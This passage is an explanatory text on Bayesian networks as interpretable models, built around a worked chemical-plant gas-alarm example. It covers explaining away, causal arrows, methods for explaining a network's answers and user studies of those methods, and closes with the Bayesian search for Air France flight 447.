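Anyone who can't wait for better tools for interpreting deep networks can use a model with readable parts, such as a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a graph of named variables, with probabilities that specify how each variable depends on others. It is named after Bayes' rule, which it uses to calculate its answers. *A Brief Introduction to Graphical Models and Bayesian Networks* points out that using one does not commit anyone to Bayesian methods in general.

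### Nodes, arrows and tables

Each node in the graph stands for a variable, such as whether a pipe is leaking. An arrow runs from one variable to another that depends on it directly, and the variables with arrows into a node are that node's parents. The arrows must not form a loop. Each node has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of the node's values for every combination of its parents' values. A node without parents has only a prior probability.

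*Bayesian Networks* (Pearl and Russell, 2000) gives the example of a slippery pavement. The season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on, either of which can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement may be slippery. The graph has no arrow from the season to slipperiness, because the season affects slipperiness only by affecting whether the pavement is wet. If the pavement could also freeze, the designer might have to add that arrow.

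Each missing arrow is therefore an assumption. Once the values of a node's parents are known, nothing else changes the node's probability except news about its own effects, direct or indirect. This lets the designer write the joint probability, which is the probability that all the variables take particular values at once, as a product with one factor from each table:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

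The joint probabilities determine the probability of any variables given any others. Writing them all down is impractical, since 30 yes-or-no variables have more than a billion combinations. But if no variable has more than three parents, the network's tables need at most 240 rows in total.

### A plant alarm, worked in full

In an invented example, a chemical plant has a gas alarm. At any check, the probability of a leak is 0.01 and the probability of a sensor fault is 0.05. Both are parents of the alarm. No arrow connects the leak and the fault, because the designers assume that neither makes the other more likely.

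If there is a leak, the alarm sounds with probability 0.95, whether or not the sensor is faulty. With a fault alone it sounds with probability 0.50, and with neither, 0.01. The product formula becomes

$$P(\text{leak}, \text{fault}, \text{alarm}) = P(\text{leak}) \times P(\text{fault}) \times P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{leak}, \text{fault})$$

There are four ways for the alarm to sound:

| Leak | Fault | Probability of this combination | Probability of an alarm | Product |
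|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 | 0.95 | 0.000475 |
| yes | no | 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095 | 0.95 | 0.009025 |
| no | yes | 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495 | 0.50 | 0.024750 |
| no | no | 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405 | 0.01 | 0.009405 |

The products add up to 0.043655, so the alarm sounds at about 4.4% of checks. When it does, the probability of a leak is the share of that total from the two rows with a leak:

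$$P(\text{leak} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.000475 + 0.009025}{0.043655} \approx 0.22$$

The probability of a fault comes from the two rows with a fault:

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.000475 + 0.024750}{0.043655} \approx 0.58$$

The alarm has raised the probability of a leak from 1% to 22% and the probability of a fault from 5% to 58%. The two probabilities need not add up to 100%, because both problems may be present, or neither.

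The operator now runs a self-test on the sensor. To keep the sums simple, assume that the test is always right. If it confirms the fault, only the two rows with a fault remain:

$$P(\text{leak} \mid \text{alarm}, \text{fault}) = \frac{0.000475}{0.000475 + 0.024750} \approx 0.02$$

If the test rules the fault out, the other two rows remain:

$$P(\text{leak} \mid \text{alarm}, \text{no fault}) = \frac{0.009025}{0.009025 + 0.009405} \approx 0.49$$

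So the self-test changes the probability of a leak from 22% to either 2% or 49%, even though it checks only the sensor.

### Explaining away

The fall from 22% to 2% is an example of explaining away, in which one cause becomes less probable when someone confirms another cause of the same evidence. Kim and Pearl illustrated this in their 1983 paper, *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems*. A neighbour phones Mr Holmes to say that Holmes's burglar alarm is ringing. On his way home, Holmes hears a radio report of an earthquake. Burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated, but the earthquake accounts for the alarm, so a burglary becomes less likely.

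Likelihood ratios show why this happens in the plant. If the sensor is working, an alarm is 95 times as likely with a leak as without one (0.95 against 0.01). If the sensor is faulty, an alarm is only 1.9 times as likely (0.95 against 0.50). The operator can therefore use the self-test to judge how strongly the alarm indicates a leak. Without an alarm to explain, a confirmed fault would barely change the probability of a leak.

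People often treat explaining away as a general rule, but it depends on how the causes combine. Henrion and Druzdzel (1991, posted online 2013), in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, worked out the exact condition for two causes that are independent beforehand. For the plant, it is

$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{both}) \times P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{neither}) < P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{leak only}) \times P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{fault only})$$

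The left side is 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 and the right side is 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475, so the condition holds easily. If the left side is larger, confirming one cause makes the other more likely. Henrion and Druzdzel give an example of smoke from a fire that needs both flammable material and a source of ignition. Suppose smoke appears with probability 0.9 when both are present and 0.05 otherwise. The left side is then 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and the right side is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so an operator who smells smoke and finds spilled solvent should worry more about a spark.

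The effect can also pass through several variables. In another of Henrion and Druzdzel's examples, a man starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house, either from a cold or from an allergy to a cat. With their numbers, the probability of a cold is 52%. Paw prints on the furniture suggest a cat, which lowers the probability of a cold to about 27%. Barking from the next room suggests that a dog left the prints, which makes a cat less likely and raises the probability of a cold to 44%. Most of the people they tested got the direction of these changes right fairly easily, though they hardly ever used numbers.

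### The same alarm at a safer plant

Now suppose a newer plant installs the same alarm, but leaks there are ten times rarer, with a prior of 0.001. All the other numbers stay the same. The two rows with a leak now add up to 0.00095, and the two without add up to 0.0344655:

$$P(\text{leak} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.00095}{0.00095 + 0.0344655} \approx 0.027$$

The probability of a leak after an alarm is now about 2.7% instead of 22%. Even if the self-test rules out a fault, it rises only to about 9%. The drop from 22% to 2.7% comes entirely from a number that the alarm does not measure, and it could change the operator's decision from evacuating the building to sending a technician.

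As with the disease test, a wrong prior gives a wrong answer. But the prior is a single labelled number, so a safety engineer can check it against the plant's leak records and replace it. A deep network trained on data from the old plant would have learned that plant's leak rate, but no single weight would hold it.

### Where the arrows and numbers come from

Designers can build a network from expert judgment, data or both. Experts usually supply the arrows by naming each variable's direct causes. Kim and Pearl recommend asking them for the probability of an effect given its cause, because people can judge this more easily and accurately than the reverse. This probability can also carry over from one site to another. In the plant example, the probability that a leak sets off the alarm is 95% at both sites, but the probability that an alarm means a leak is 22% at one and 2.7% at the other.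 An expert who estimated the latter from experience at the old plant would give the wrong figure for the new one.

With good records, designers can estimate the tables by counting. If the alarm sounded during 100 of 200 checks with a faulty sensor and no leak, the entry is 0.50. Counting is unreliable for rare combinations. A leak and a fault would coincide only about five times in 10,000 checks, so an expert may still have to supply that row.

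Programs can also search for the arrows. Pearl and Russell describe methods that look for a graph that fits the data well without being too complicated. These methods can often find which variables are linked, but the direction of the links is harder to find.

A graph of just the plant's leak and alarm, without the sensor fault, could have its arrow pointing either way. If the arrow runs from leak to alarm, the tables contain a 1% probability of a leak, a 95% probability of an alarm if there is a leak, and a 3.45% probability of an alarm if there isn't. If it runs from alarm to leak, they contain a 4.4% probability of an alarm, a 22% probability of a leak if there is an alarm, and a 0.05% probability of a leak if there isn't. Apart from rounding, the two networks give the same probability to every combination of leak and alarm, so more records of leaks and alarms won't help determine which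 way the arrow should point.

*Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) shows which networks share this problem. Suppose corrosion causes leaks and leaks cause a smell of gas. Reversing both arrows, or making the leak the cause of both corrosion and the smell, gives a network that can fit exactly the same data. In all three versions, corrosion and the smell are related, but someone who knows whether there is a leak learns nothing more about one from the other.

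When two arrows meet at the same node and no link joins the two causes directly, data can in principle settle the direction of both arrows. In the plant, leaks and faults are unrelated across all checks but become related among the checks where the alarm sounded, and no other arrangement of the same links produces this pattern. Verma and Pearl proved that two networks are equivalent exactly when they have the same links and the same meetings of this kind. The directions of some other arrows then follow, because reversing them would create a new meeting of this kind or a loop.

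The number of equivalent networks can be very large. Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025), in *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*, use the fact that an arrow is reversible exactly when the nodes at its two ends have the same other parents. If a network has 20 reversible arrows that share no nodes, each can point either way, which gives more than a million equivalent networks. Earlier studies found few equivalents on average, but they weighted all possible graphs equally, most of which have many arrows. Jahn and colleagues proved that for random graphs with only a few arrows per variable, which they consider more realistic, the expected number grows exponentially with the number of variables. They conclude that researchers need experiments or stronger assumptions to narrow the possibilities.

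### When the arrows mean causes

The direction of the arrows matters when someone intends to change something, but it doesn't affect the answers to some of an operator's questions. A network with only a leak and an alarm, for example, gives a 22% probability of a leak after an alarm whichever way the arrow points.

Suppose a technician presses a button that makes the alarm sound. An alarm is normally evidence of a leak, but this one is not, because the technician set it off. The probability of a leak should therefore stay at 1%. Pearl and Russell handle such an action by fixing the node's value and deleting all the arrows into it. In the network with an arrow from leak to alarm, this deletes that arrow and leaves the probability of a leak at 1%. In the reversed network, no arrow points into the alarm, so nothing is deleted. That network would wrongly give a 22% probability of a leak, because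 its arrow treats the alarm as a cause of the leak.

Pearl and Russell call a network causal if deleting the arrows into a node gives the right probabilities after someone sets that node's value. By this definition, an arrow from fire to smoke is causal and the reverse arrow isn't, although either can describe the same observations. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) also warns that arrows in a Bayesian network have no causal interpretation by themselves.

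To predict whether closing a valve will lower the pressure, an operator needs a network whose arrows are supported by something beyond observational data, such as engineering knowledge or an experiment. The designers also have to include any common cause that matters. If corrosion damages both pipes and sensors, leaks and sensor faults tend to occur together, and a network without a corrosion node will lower the probability of a leak too much when a fault is confirmed.

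### What the network costs

Each two-valued parent doubles the size of a node's probability table. An alarm with ten such parents needs $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ rows, and no engineer could estimate each one carefully.

The usual shortcut is the noisy-OR. It assumes that each cause, when present, has its own probability of triggering the effect, and that these triggers work independently. The effect then fails to occur only if every cause that is present fails to trigger it and no unlisted cause does so either:

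$$P(\text{effect}) = 1 - (1 - b) \prod_{\text{causes present}} (1 - s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the strength of cause $i$, and $b$ is the probability of the effect when none of the listed causes is present. Ten causes need 11 numbers instead of 1,024. In the plant, designers who used the noisy-OR would need only three of the four alarm probabilities. The formula would give about 0.975 for the fourth, for a leak and a fault together, instead of 0.95, which hardly changes any of the answers. But the noisy-OR would be badly wrong for the solvent fire, because neither solvent nor a spark can start that fire alone.

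The calculation can also become too slow. The plant has only four combinations of leak and fault to add up, but 40 unknown yes-or-no variables have more than a trillion. Programs avoid most of this work by removing one variable at a time. They combine the tables that include the variable, add up over its values, and keep the smaller table that results. If the 40 variables form a single chain, none of these intermediate tables involves more than three variables, and the program finishes almost immediately.

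When many variables affect one another through several routes, removing one variable from the calculation combines its neighbours into a larger table. The time and memory needed grow exponentially with the number of variables in the largest table, so they depend more on the most densely connected part of the graph than on the total number of nodes. If that part forces 30 yes-or-no variables into one table, the table has more than a billion entries, and one more variable doubles it. Cooper (1990) proved in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* that exact inference in arbitrary Bayesian networks is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as the NP-complete questions about deep networks.

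A deep network produces its output quickly, even when questions about that output take a long time to answer. In a Bayesian network, computing the output can take too long. An operator in a control room can't wait an hour for the probability of a leak. Pearl (1997, posted online 2011), in a separate article also called *Bayesian Networks*, points out that designers can estimate how long the standard exact methods will take before running them. They can then find out before installation whether a network will be fast enough. If it won't be, they can simplify the graph or use random simulation, which gives estimates that gradually improve.

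### The case for calling it explainable

The strongest argument for Bayesian networks is that a person can inspect the network's assumptions about the world as well as its outputs. Pearl and Russell call these networks direct representations of the world, whereas they see neural networks as representing a reasoning process. The leak node means a leak in every calculation, so there is no need to train a sparse autoencoder to find it, and it doesn't depend on a random seed.

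Because the assumptions are visible, people can also argue about them. An engineer who reads the plant's alarm table might object to the first row, since a faulty sensor would probably miss some leaks. Suppose a faulty sensor instead sounds the alarm half the time, whether or not there is a leak. Changing that entry from 0.95 to 0.50 lowers the probability of a leak after a confirmed fault from about 2% to 1%, and barely changes the 22%. The engineer can find the mistake without test data, correct it and see the effect, which is currently impossible with a deep network.

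The same tables also support reasoning in several directions. *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (Derks and de Waal, 2021) distinguishes predictive reasoning, which goes from causes to effects, diagnostic reasoning, which goes from effects to causes, and reasoning between causes of a shared effect. In the plant, an engineer can ask how likely the alarm is to sound if there is a leak, how likely a leak is if the alarm sounds, or how the probability of a leak would change if the sensor were also found to be faulty. A classifier trained only to predict leaks from sensor readings can be used to answer just one of these questions.

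A Bayesian network can also calculate an answer when data are missing, an advantage that *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (Heckerman, 1995) emphasizes for data analysis. Before the self-test, nobody knows whether the sensor is faulty, but the network still gives an answer of 22%. This is the average of the 2% and 49% it would give after the two possible test results, weighted by the 58% and 42% probabilities of those results. A deep network usually needs a value for every input, so someone has to fill in missing values or train the network to handle them.

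This gives the operator much of what attributions leave out. The operator can see that the network's figure is 22% because sensor faults are more common than leaks and often set off the alarm. The operator can also use the network to identify the self-test as the next check to run, and to see what the answer would be after either result. These explanations are faithful because they come from the calculation that produced the output. They may still be wrong about the plant if an arrow is missing or a probability is out of date.

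In Lipton's terms, a Bayesian network with meaningful variables is decomposable, because a person can read each table separately, but only a small one is simulatable, meaning that a person can work through the whole calculation. An operator could check the plant's four rows with a pocket calculator. With hundreds of nodes, the operator could still read each table but couldn't add up the combinations by hand.

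Correct probabilistic reasoning can also be hard to follow, even when every step is available. Derks and de Waal concede that most end users find the inner workings of Bayesian networks complicated, and that the results can seem counter-intuitive or wrong. Yuan, Lim and Lu (2011), in *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks*, write that this reasoning is harder to explain than the output of systems designed to imitate human thinking, because it follows the rules of probability instead of people's habits. An operator may therefore need a separate method to put the network's reasoning into words.

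## Explaining a Bayesian network's answer to its user

The graph of the plant alarm shows an operator that leaks and sensor faults both affect the alarm, but not why the probability of a leak is 22%. That number comes from multiplying and adding entries in the probability tables, and this arithmetic isn't in the graph. In a larger network, evidence can also affect a probability through several paths at once, both along the arrows and against them.

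In a 2002 review, Carmen Lacave and Francisco Díez sorted methods for explaining Bayesian networks into three categories, which Yuan and colleagues also use. An explanation of the model presents the network's assumptions, for example by displaying the strength of each link. An explanation of the reasoning shows how the network got from the evidence to its answer. An explanation of the evidence gives the causes that best account for what the operator has observed, such as a faulty sensor that set off an alarm. An engineer checking the network before installation mainly needs to understand the model, while an operator who hears the alarm needs to know what probably caused it and how the network arrived at its figure.

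### Weight of evidence

The simplest way to explain the reasoning is to show how much each finding counts for or against a hypothesis. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio, and logarithms turn that multiplication into addition. The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm, it is

$$W = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

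A weight of 10 decibans multiplies the odds by 10, and a weight of 3 roughly doubles them. Findings with a negative weight count against the hypothesis. Odds can also be written in decibans, with even odds at 0.

In the plant, the prior odds of a leak are 1 to 99, or −20.0 decibans. The alarm is about 27.5 times as likely with a leak as without one, which adds 14.4. The total is −5.6 decibans, which converts back to a probability of 22%. The same sum works for the other cases:

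| Situation | Prior | Alarm adds | Total | Probability of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor not yet tested | −20.0 | 14.4 | −5.6 | 22% |
| Fault confirmed | −20.0 | 2.8 | −17.2 | 2% |
| Fault ruled out | −20.0 | 19.8 | −0.2 | 49% |
| Safer plant, sensor not yet tested | −30.0 | 14.4 | −15.6 | 2.7% |

The alarm still adds 14.4 decibans in the last row, so this kind of display shows the strength of the evidence separately from the prior, whereas a probability alone combines the two.

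Yuan and colleagues cite the statistician I. J. Good's objection to showing how many percentage points each finding adds. A rise from 50% to 75% and a rise from 75% to 100% are both 25 points, but the first takes 4.8 decibans of evidence, while no finite amount of evidence could produce the second.

Weights of evidence can also mislead, because the weight of each finding depends on what is already known. A screen that gives the alarm a weight of 14.4 decibans is correct only until someone tests the sensor. The fault's weight changes too, from 0 before the alarm sounds to −11.6 afterwards. An operator who learns of the alarm first would see 14.4 followed by −11.6, and one who learns of the fault first would see 0 followed by 2.8. Both end at log-odds of −17.2 decibans. Shapley values average over the possible orders, which is why they failed to distinguish the two shutdown rules. It would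 be safer to show the alarm and the fault as one item worth 2.8 decibans, with a note that the alarm counts for little because the sensor is faulty.

Users may also be surprised when a variable has more than two values, because new information can raise the support for one value yet lower its probability. In *Strategies for Generating Micro Explanations for Bayesian Belief Networks*, Sember and Zukerman (about 1989, posted online 2013) give an example with three competing hypotheses. New information about their causes raises the support for the first from 0.30 to 0.33 and for the second from 0.38 to 0.46, and lowers the support for the third from 0.32 to 0.21. A user would expect the first hypothesis to become more probable, but its probability falls from 45% to 43%. Other evidence had already almost ruled out the third hypothesis, so the first was in effect competing only with the second,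 whose support grew by a larger percentage. Their method works out what the user probably expects and gives this longer explanation only when the probability moves in the opposite direction.

### Two ways to name a cause

An operator may just want to know what happened. One answer is the most probable explanation, which is the combination of values for all the unobserved variables that has the highest probability given the evidence. After the plant's alarm, that combination is a faulty sensor and no leak, with a probability of 57%.

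This is easy to read, but it leaves out the other 43%. An operator who sees only "faulty sensor, no leak" can't tell that the network's probability of a leak is more than one in five.

The answer can also depend on how many values the designer gives a variable. Yuan and colleagues discuss a Mr Smith, who usually goes hiking on his holiday if he is healthy and stays at home if he isn't. The observation to explain is that he is alive afterwards. If the network has a single value for hiking, the most probable explanation is that he was healthy and went hiking. If the designer splits hiking into 100 equally likely trails, each trail gets a hundredth of the probability of hiking, and the most probable explanation becomes that he was ill and stayed at home.

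Listing only the most probable cause doesn't solve the problem. In another of their examples, current flows through an electric circuit when it should not, which means that some gates are defective. Gate B is the most likely to be defective, at 65%, but a defect in B cannot let current through unless gate C or D is defective too.

Yuan and colleagues propose the most relevant explanation instead. Their method considers every combination of causes, including partial ones that leave some variables out, and picks the combination $x$ with the highest generalised Bayes factor for the evidence $e$:

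$$\text{GBF}(x; e) = \frac{P(e \mid x)}{P(e \mid \text{not } x)}$$

This is the ratio used in the weight of evidence, applied to a whole combination of values. Choosing explanations by this ratio tends to leave out variables that add little. Derks and de Waal compared the most probable explanation with the most relevant explanation on the Asia network, a small teaching example about lung disease in which one variable is a recent trip to Asia. For a patient who is short of breath, the most probable explanation included smoking and bronchitis, but also values for the trip and the X-ray, which seem irrelevant. The most relevant explanation was bronchitis alone, with a factor of 6.1, compared with 2.0 for the runner-up.

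In the plant, however, the most relevant explanation could badly mislead an operator. The generalised Bayes factor is 27.5 for a leak, 26.0 for a fault and 25.1 for a fault without a leak, so the most relevant explanation is narrowly a leak, even though a fault is far more probable (58% against 22%). The factor measures how much the alarm raised the odds of a cause, and the odds of a very unlikely cause can rise a lot and still be low. Both methods are correct by their own definitions, but they give the operator different answers. A screen that shows either answer should show its probability next to it.

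### Whether to act yet

Derks and de Waal add the explanation of decisions to Lacave and Díez's categories. It covers whether the operator knows enough to act and, if not, what to find out first.

One measure for this is the same-decision probability, the probability that the operator would make the same decision after learning something still unknown. Suppose the plant's rule is to evacuate whenever the probability of a leak exceeds 10%. At 22%, the operator should evacuate. The self-test has a 58% chance of confirming a fault, which would lower the probability of a leak to 2% and cancel the evacuation. The remaining 42% is the same-decision probability, because ruling the fault out would leave the decision unchanged. The self-test is therefore well worth running if it takes only a few seconds. If the rule were to evacuate above 1%, the operator would evacuate after either result, so waiting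 for the test would gain nothing.

Sensitivity analysis applies the same idea to the tables. The engineer changes one entry at a time and watches the output. Halving the probability that a faulty sensor sounds the alarm when there is no leak, from 0.50 to 0.25, raises the output from 22% to 30%. Changing the entry for a leak and a fault together barely affects the output. An engineer with time to check only one of these numbers should check how often faulty sensors give false alarms.

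### Putting the reasoning into sentences

Attempts to turn these calculations into English go back to at least the 1980s. *An Explanation Mechanism for Bayesian Inferencing Systems* (Norton, 1986, posted online 2013) describes a program that filled in the blanks of prepared sentences. In the paper's example, the program explained that a driver was less likely to get a ticket because the driver was less likely to be impaired. Ordinary users saw only that statement, while engineers also saw the strength of the correlation and the probabilities before and after, such as a fall from 0.09 to 0.06 for the ticket. Without information about causes, the program could reverse cause and effect and report that the car was more likely to be faulty because the driver was more likely to get a ticket.

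*What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?* (Butz, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) summarises several later approaches, including Kyrimi and Marsh's method, which explains an answer in three levels so that a busy doctor can stop early. The first level lists the findings that matter and whether each supports the conclusion. The second shows the intermediate variables through which the evidence affects the conclusion, and the third shows how the evidence changed each of them. For a patient who isn't short of breath, the first level might report that normal breathing has raised the probability of having no bronchitis from 55% to 81%.

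Vlek and colleagues developed a method for criminal cases that organises the evidence into stories. Each story, such as one account of a killing, gets its own node in the network, and the network calculates how far the evidence supports or undermines it. This suits people who think in stories, but somebody has to write the stories first, so a true account that nobody thought of won't appear. A method by Timmer and colleagues extracts the chains of reasoning that lead to a conclusion and draws them as a tree of arguments, without using stories.

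*Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) describes the most detailed recent method. A factor argument is a route, or several joined routes, by which evidence reaches the variable the user cares about. The program finds the routes, estimates how much the evidence changes the odds at each step, and ranks the arguments by strength. It then presents the strongest few in template sentences. Given an abnormal X-ray and no tuberculosis, for example, the text first explains that the X-ray makes "tuberculosis or cancer" more likely, and then that the absence of tuberculosis points to cancer.

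The program also has to decide which routes to present together. Suppose an event happens only if two independent causes are both present, and each is present half the time. The event starts with a probability of 25%, and confirming one cause raises it to 50%, which multiplies the odds by 3. If the program treated the causes as separate arguments, confirming both would multiply the odds by 9 and give 75%, although the event would actually be certain. The program therefore compares the product of the separate effects with the joint effect, and merges the arguments if the difference is too large. In the plant, a check like this would keep a program from presenting the alarm and the sensor fault as unrelated points.

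### Faithful networks, unfaithful explanations

Sevilla and colleagues estimate each argument's effect with a heuristic, so the explanation can differ from the network's own calculation. They measured the difference on seven networks with 5 to 37 variables, using 200 random combinations of evidence and target for each. On average, the probability implied by the arguments differed by 7 to 14 percentage points from the result of message passing, a standard inference method that is itself approximate in some networks. The two sets of probabilities ranked cases in almost the same order, with correlations of at least 0.92, but the heuristic tended to overestimate the strength of the evidence.

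An error of 10 points could turn the plant's 22% into 12% or 32%. The text would probably still show the operator which findings mattered most, but the operator should take the probability from the network. These are post-hoc explanations, like LIME's, but an engineer can check them against a calculation in which every number has a meaning. The method becomes slow as networks grow, and Sevilla and colleagues recommend it for networks of around 20 variables.

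Translating numbers into words loses more information. The templates use "strongly" for any change in log odds between 1 and 10. On the natural-log scale, which *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (Sevilla, 2021) used for an earlier version, "strongly" covers evidence that multiplies the odds by anything from about 3 to about 22,000. If a designer applied the same thresholds to the plant's likelihood ratios, the explanation would say the alarm "strongly" supports a leak both when the sensor is untested and the probability of a leak is 22%, and when the sensor is known to be working and the probability is 49%.

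Even an explanation produced from a template can be false. In the opening example of Sevilla's 2021 paper, the patient does not have bronchitis, but one argument in the explanation begins with the statement that the patient does. This may just be a mistake made in preparing the paper, but a nurse would notice such an error only by comparing the text with the patient's record.

### What users made of the explanations

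Butz and colleagues showed 20 people from different professions a Bayesian network for a homicide case, along with explanations produced by four methods: Kyrimi and Marsh's levels, Vlek's scenarios, Timmer's argument tree, and a written account of the most probable explanation. Eight participants had never heard of Bayesian networks, and only three claimed a basic knowledge of them.

Surprisingly, eleven people said the bare network gave the most insight, compared with four for the scenarios and three for the written account. The network also tied with the scenarios as the easiest to understand. Thirteen people could draw no conclusion from the researchers' table of Kyrimi and Marsh's levels, and eleven voted it the most confusing. Six complained that the written account didn't sound natural, although four found it the easiest to understand.

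These results are weak evidence, because Butz and colleagues measured whether people felt they understood and did not check whether they were right. The homicide network came from Vlek's own work, which may have favoured the scenarios. Kyrimi and Marsh designed their method for clinicians, but most of the participants did not know its terms, and Butz and colleagues found it hard to tell from the original paper what a reader needed to know beforehand. Their follow-up, *Investigating the understandability of XAI methods for enhanced user experience* (2022), again compared four methods by asking people how well they felt they understood.

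Sevilla and colleagues tested their factor arguments against a later version of Kyrimi and Marsh's method and a plain statement of how the probability had changed. They recruited 25 people with backgrounds in computing and engineering and dropped four who had misunderstood the task or rushed it. Each participant judged explanations of two cases from the Asia network. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated how well each explanation helped them understand why the probability had changed:

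| Explanation | Helped understanding | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 3.24 | 9 |
| Kyrimi and Marsh's method | 3.15 | 5 |
| Factor arguments | 4.10 | 27 |

The factor arguments clearly did better, but they were not easier to follow than the plain statement by a statistically significant margin. Some participants found them too detailed, and many thought a combination of the two would help most. That seems a sensible design for an operator, who would see the new probability first, with the reasoning available underneath. The participants were technically trained, had no time limit and typically took about 25 minutes. Nobody tested whether they could predict or correct the network's answer.

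*Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public* (Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, 2025) tested the factor arguments on 124 people with varied backgrounds. After a short introduction and a five-question quiz, each participant saw a prediction about car insurance, first without an explanation and then with one. Most participants grasped the basic ideas, and their ratings of understanding and trust rose significantly after the explanation, though some of that improvement could have come from seeing the prediction a second time.

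Babakov and colleagues left reasoning between causes out of their introduction because they thought it might be too difficult for the public. Explaining away depends on this reasoning, which makes the difference between 2% and 49% in the plant. If ordinary users can't follow it without training, operators' training should cover it first. Higher trust helps only when the network's answer is right.

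### Language models as narrators

A language model could explain a network's output in more natural prose than templates can, and could answer follow-up questions. Few studies seem to have tested how faithfully language models do this, and both Sevilla's and Babakov's studies used templates. Some recent work uses language models to build the network instead. *ANCHOR* (2026) combines factors proposed by a language model with explicit Bayesian calculation, and reports better calibrated probabilities and a reasoning trail that people can audit. It also warns that the language model's biases or invented structures may carry over into the network. Even a faithful explanation of the network would then repeat those errors.

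A language model is less risky when it only describes an existing Bayesian network, because a program can check what it writes. If the model writes that the confirmed fault makes a leak less likely, the program can run the network with and without the fault and confirm that the probability falls from 22% to 2%. Most sentences in a deep network's chain of thought can't be checked this way. The program would still have to look for omissions, because an explanation of the plant alarm could be entirely true and still not mention that the sensor was faulty.

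## Bayesian models in real critical decisions

The plant alarm is an invented example with only two causes. In real decisions, many of the probabilities are guesses, and people may learn only afterwards which guesses were wrong. The search for a lost airliner is unusually well documented because the analysts published their assumptions and later wrote about what they would change.

### The search for Air France flight 447

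Air France flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. Its messages stopped about four minutes after its last position report, so investigators concluded that the wreck lay within 40 nautical miles of that position. That left about 17,000 square kilometres to search, according to *Sea Search Operations* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigator. Three underwater searches in 2009 and 2010 found nothing. The BEA then asked a team of analysts where the wreck was most likely to be. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes how they worked it out.

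The team's prior was a weighted average of three maps:

| Map | Basis | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread | every point in the circle is equally likely | 35% |
| Past crashes | nine airliners that lost control at cruising height, all of which hit the ground or sea within 20 nautical miles | 35% |
| Reverse drift | positions of recovered bodies, moved back in time with estimates of wind and current | 30% |

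The team chose the weights subjectively after discussions with the BEA. It gave the reverse-drift map the lowest weight because the currents were so uncertain. The data on past crashes were probably the most useful input. The wreck lay about 6.5 nautical miles from the last known position. By a rough calculation, the probability of it being that close was under 3% on the even-spread map and 28% on the past-crash map.

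The team represented the prior as 75,000 points on the seabed, all with the same weight. After each failed search, a program updated the weight $w_n$ of every point with Bayes' rule:

$$w_n^{\text{new}} = \frac{(1 - p_n)\,w_n}{\sum_m (1 - p_m)\,w_m}$$

Here $p_n$ is the probability that the search would have found the wreck if the wreck had been at point $n$. Suppose an area holds 20% of the probability, and a sonar would detect a wreck there 90% of the time. If the sonar finds nothing, the area keeps a tenth of its weight, or 0.02, while the rest of the map keeps 0.80. The area's new probability is 0.02/0.82, or about 2.4%, and every other area becomes a little more likely.

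The team capped each sensor's detection probability at 0.9, because estimates from manufacturers and operators tend to be optimistic. It was even more cautious about the first search, in which aircraft and ships had looked for floating debris for almost six days without finding any. Such a long failure was hard to believe under the team's own assumptions, so the team assigned a 70% probability that this search had been ineffective for some unknown reason.

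### The silent beacons

Each of the aircraft's two flight recorders had a beacon that should have started sending sound pulses on contact with water. For 31 days in 2009, two ships towed hydrophones along the expected flight path without detecting either beacon.

To use this silence as evidence, the team needed the probability that the hydrophones would have detected a beacon within range. It estimated that they would detect a working beacon 90% of the time, and that each beacon had an 80% chance of surviving the crash. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the probability of detecting at least one was 92%. If they survived or failed together, it was 72%. The team gave the second case three times the weight of the first, for an average of 77%. It therefore reduced the probability of each point within range to 23% of its previous value, then rescaled all the probabilities to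 sum to 1.

That one figure had a large effect on the map. In an earlier conference paper, *Search Analysis for the Underwater Wreckage of Air France Flight 447*, the team calculated that all the underwater searches together had a 58% chance of finding the wreck, but only 29% if both beacons had failed. The team had doubts about the beacons, so it also produced a second map that assumed neither had worked. On that map, the area near the last known position was highly probable, although the hydrophones had already covered it.

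The BEA planned to start the next search at the centre of the circle and leave out only the areas sonar had already covered. The search began on 25 March 2011. Photographs confirmed the wreck on 3 April, at a depth of about 3,900 metres, in an area the hydrophones had passed through on 22 and 23 June 2009.

Nobody knows for certain why the hydrophones detected nothing. Stone and colleagues report that the one recovered beacon gave no signal even with a fully charged battery, and conclude that the crash damaged it. The BEA reports only that the beacon's signal was abnormal with a new battery, and calls the examination inconclusive because nobody could determine, after two years, the beacon's condition just after the crash.

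### Mistakes that a reader can check

*Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (Welsh, 2014) pointed out that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had ruled out the area as already searched. Under Bayes' rule, a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. The 23% that the team left in place kept the area containing the wreck under consideration.

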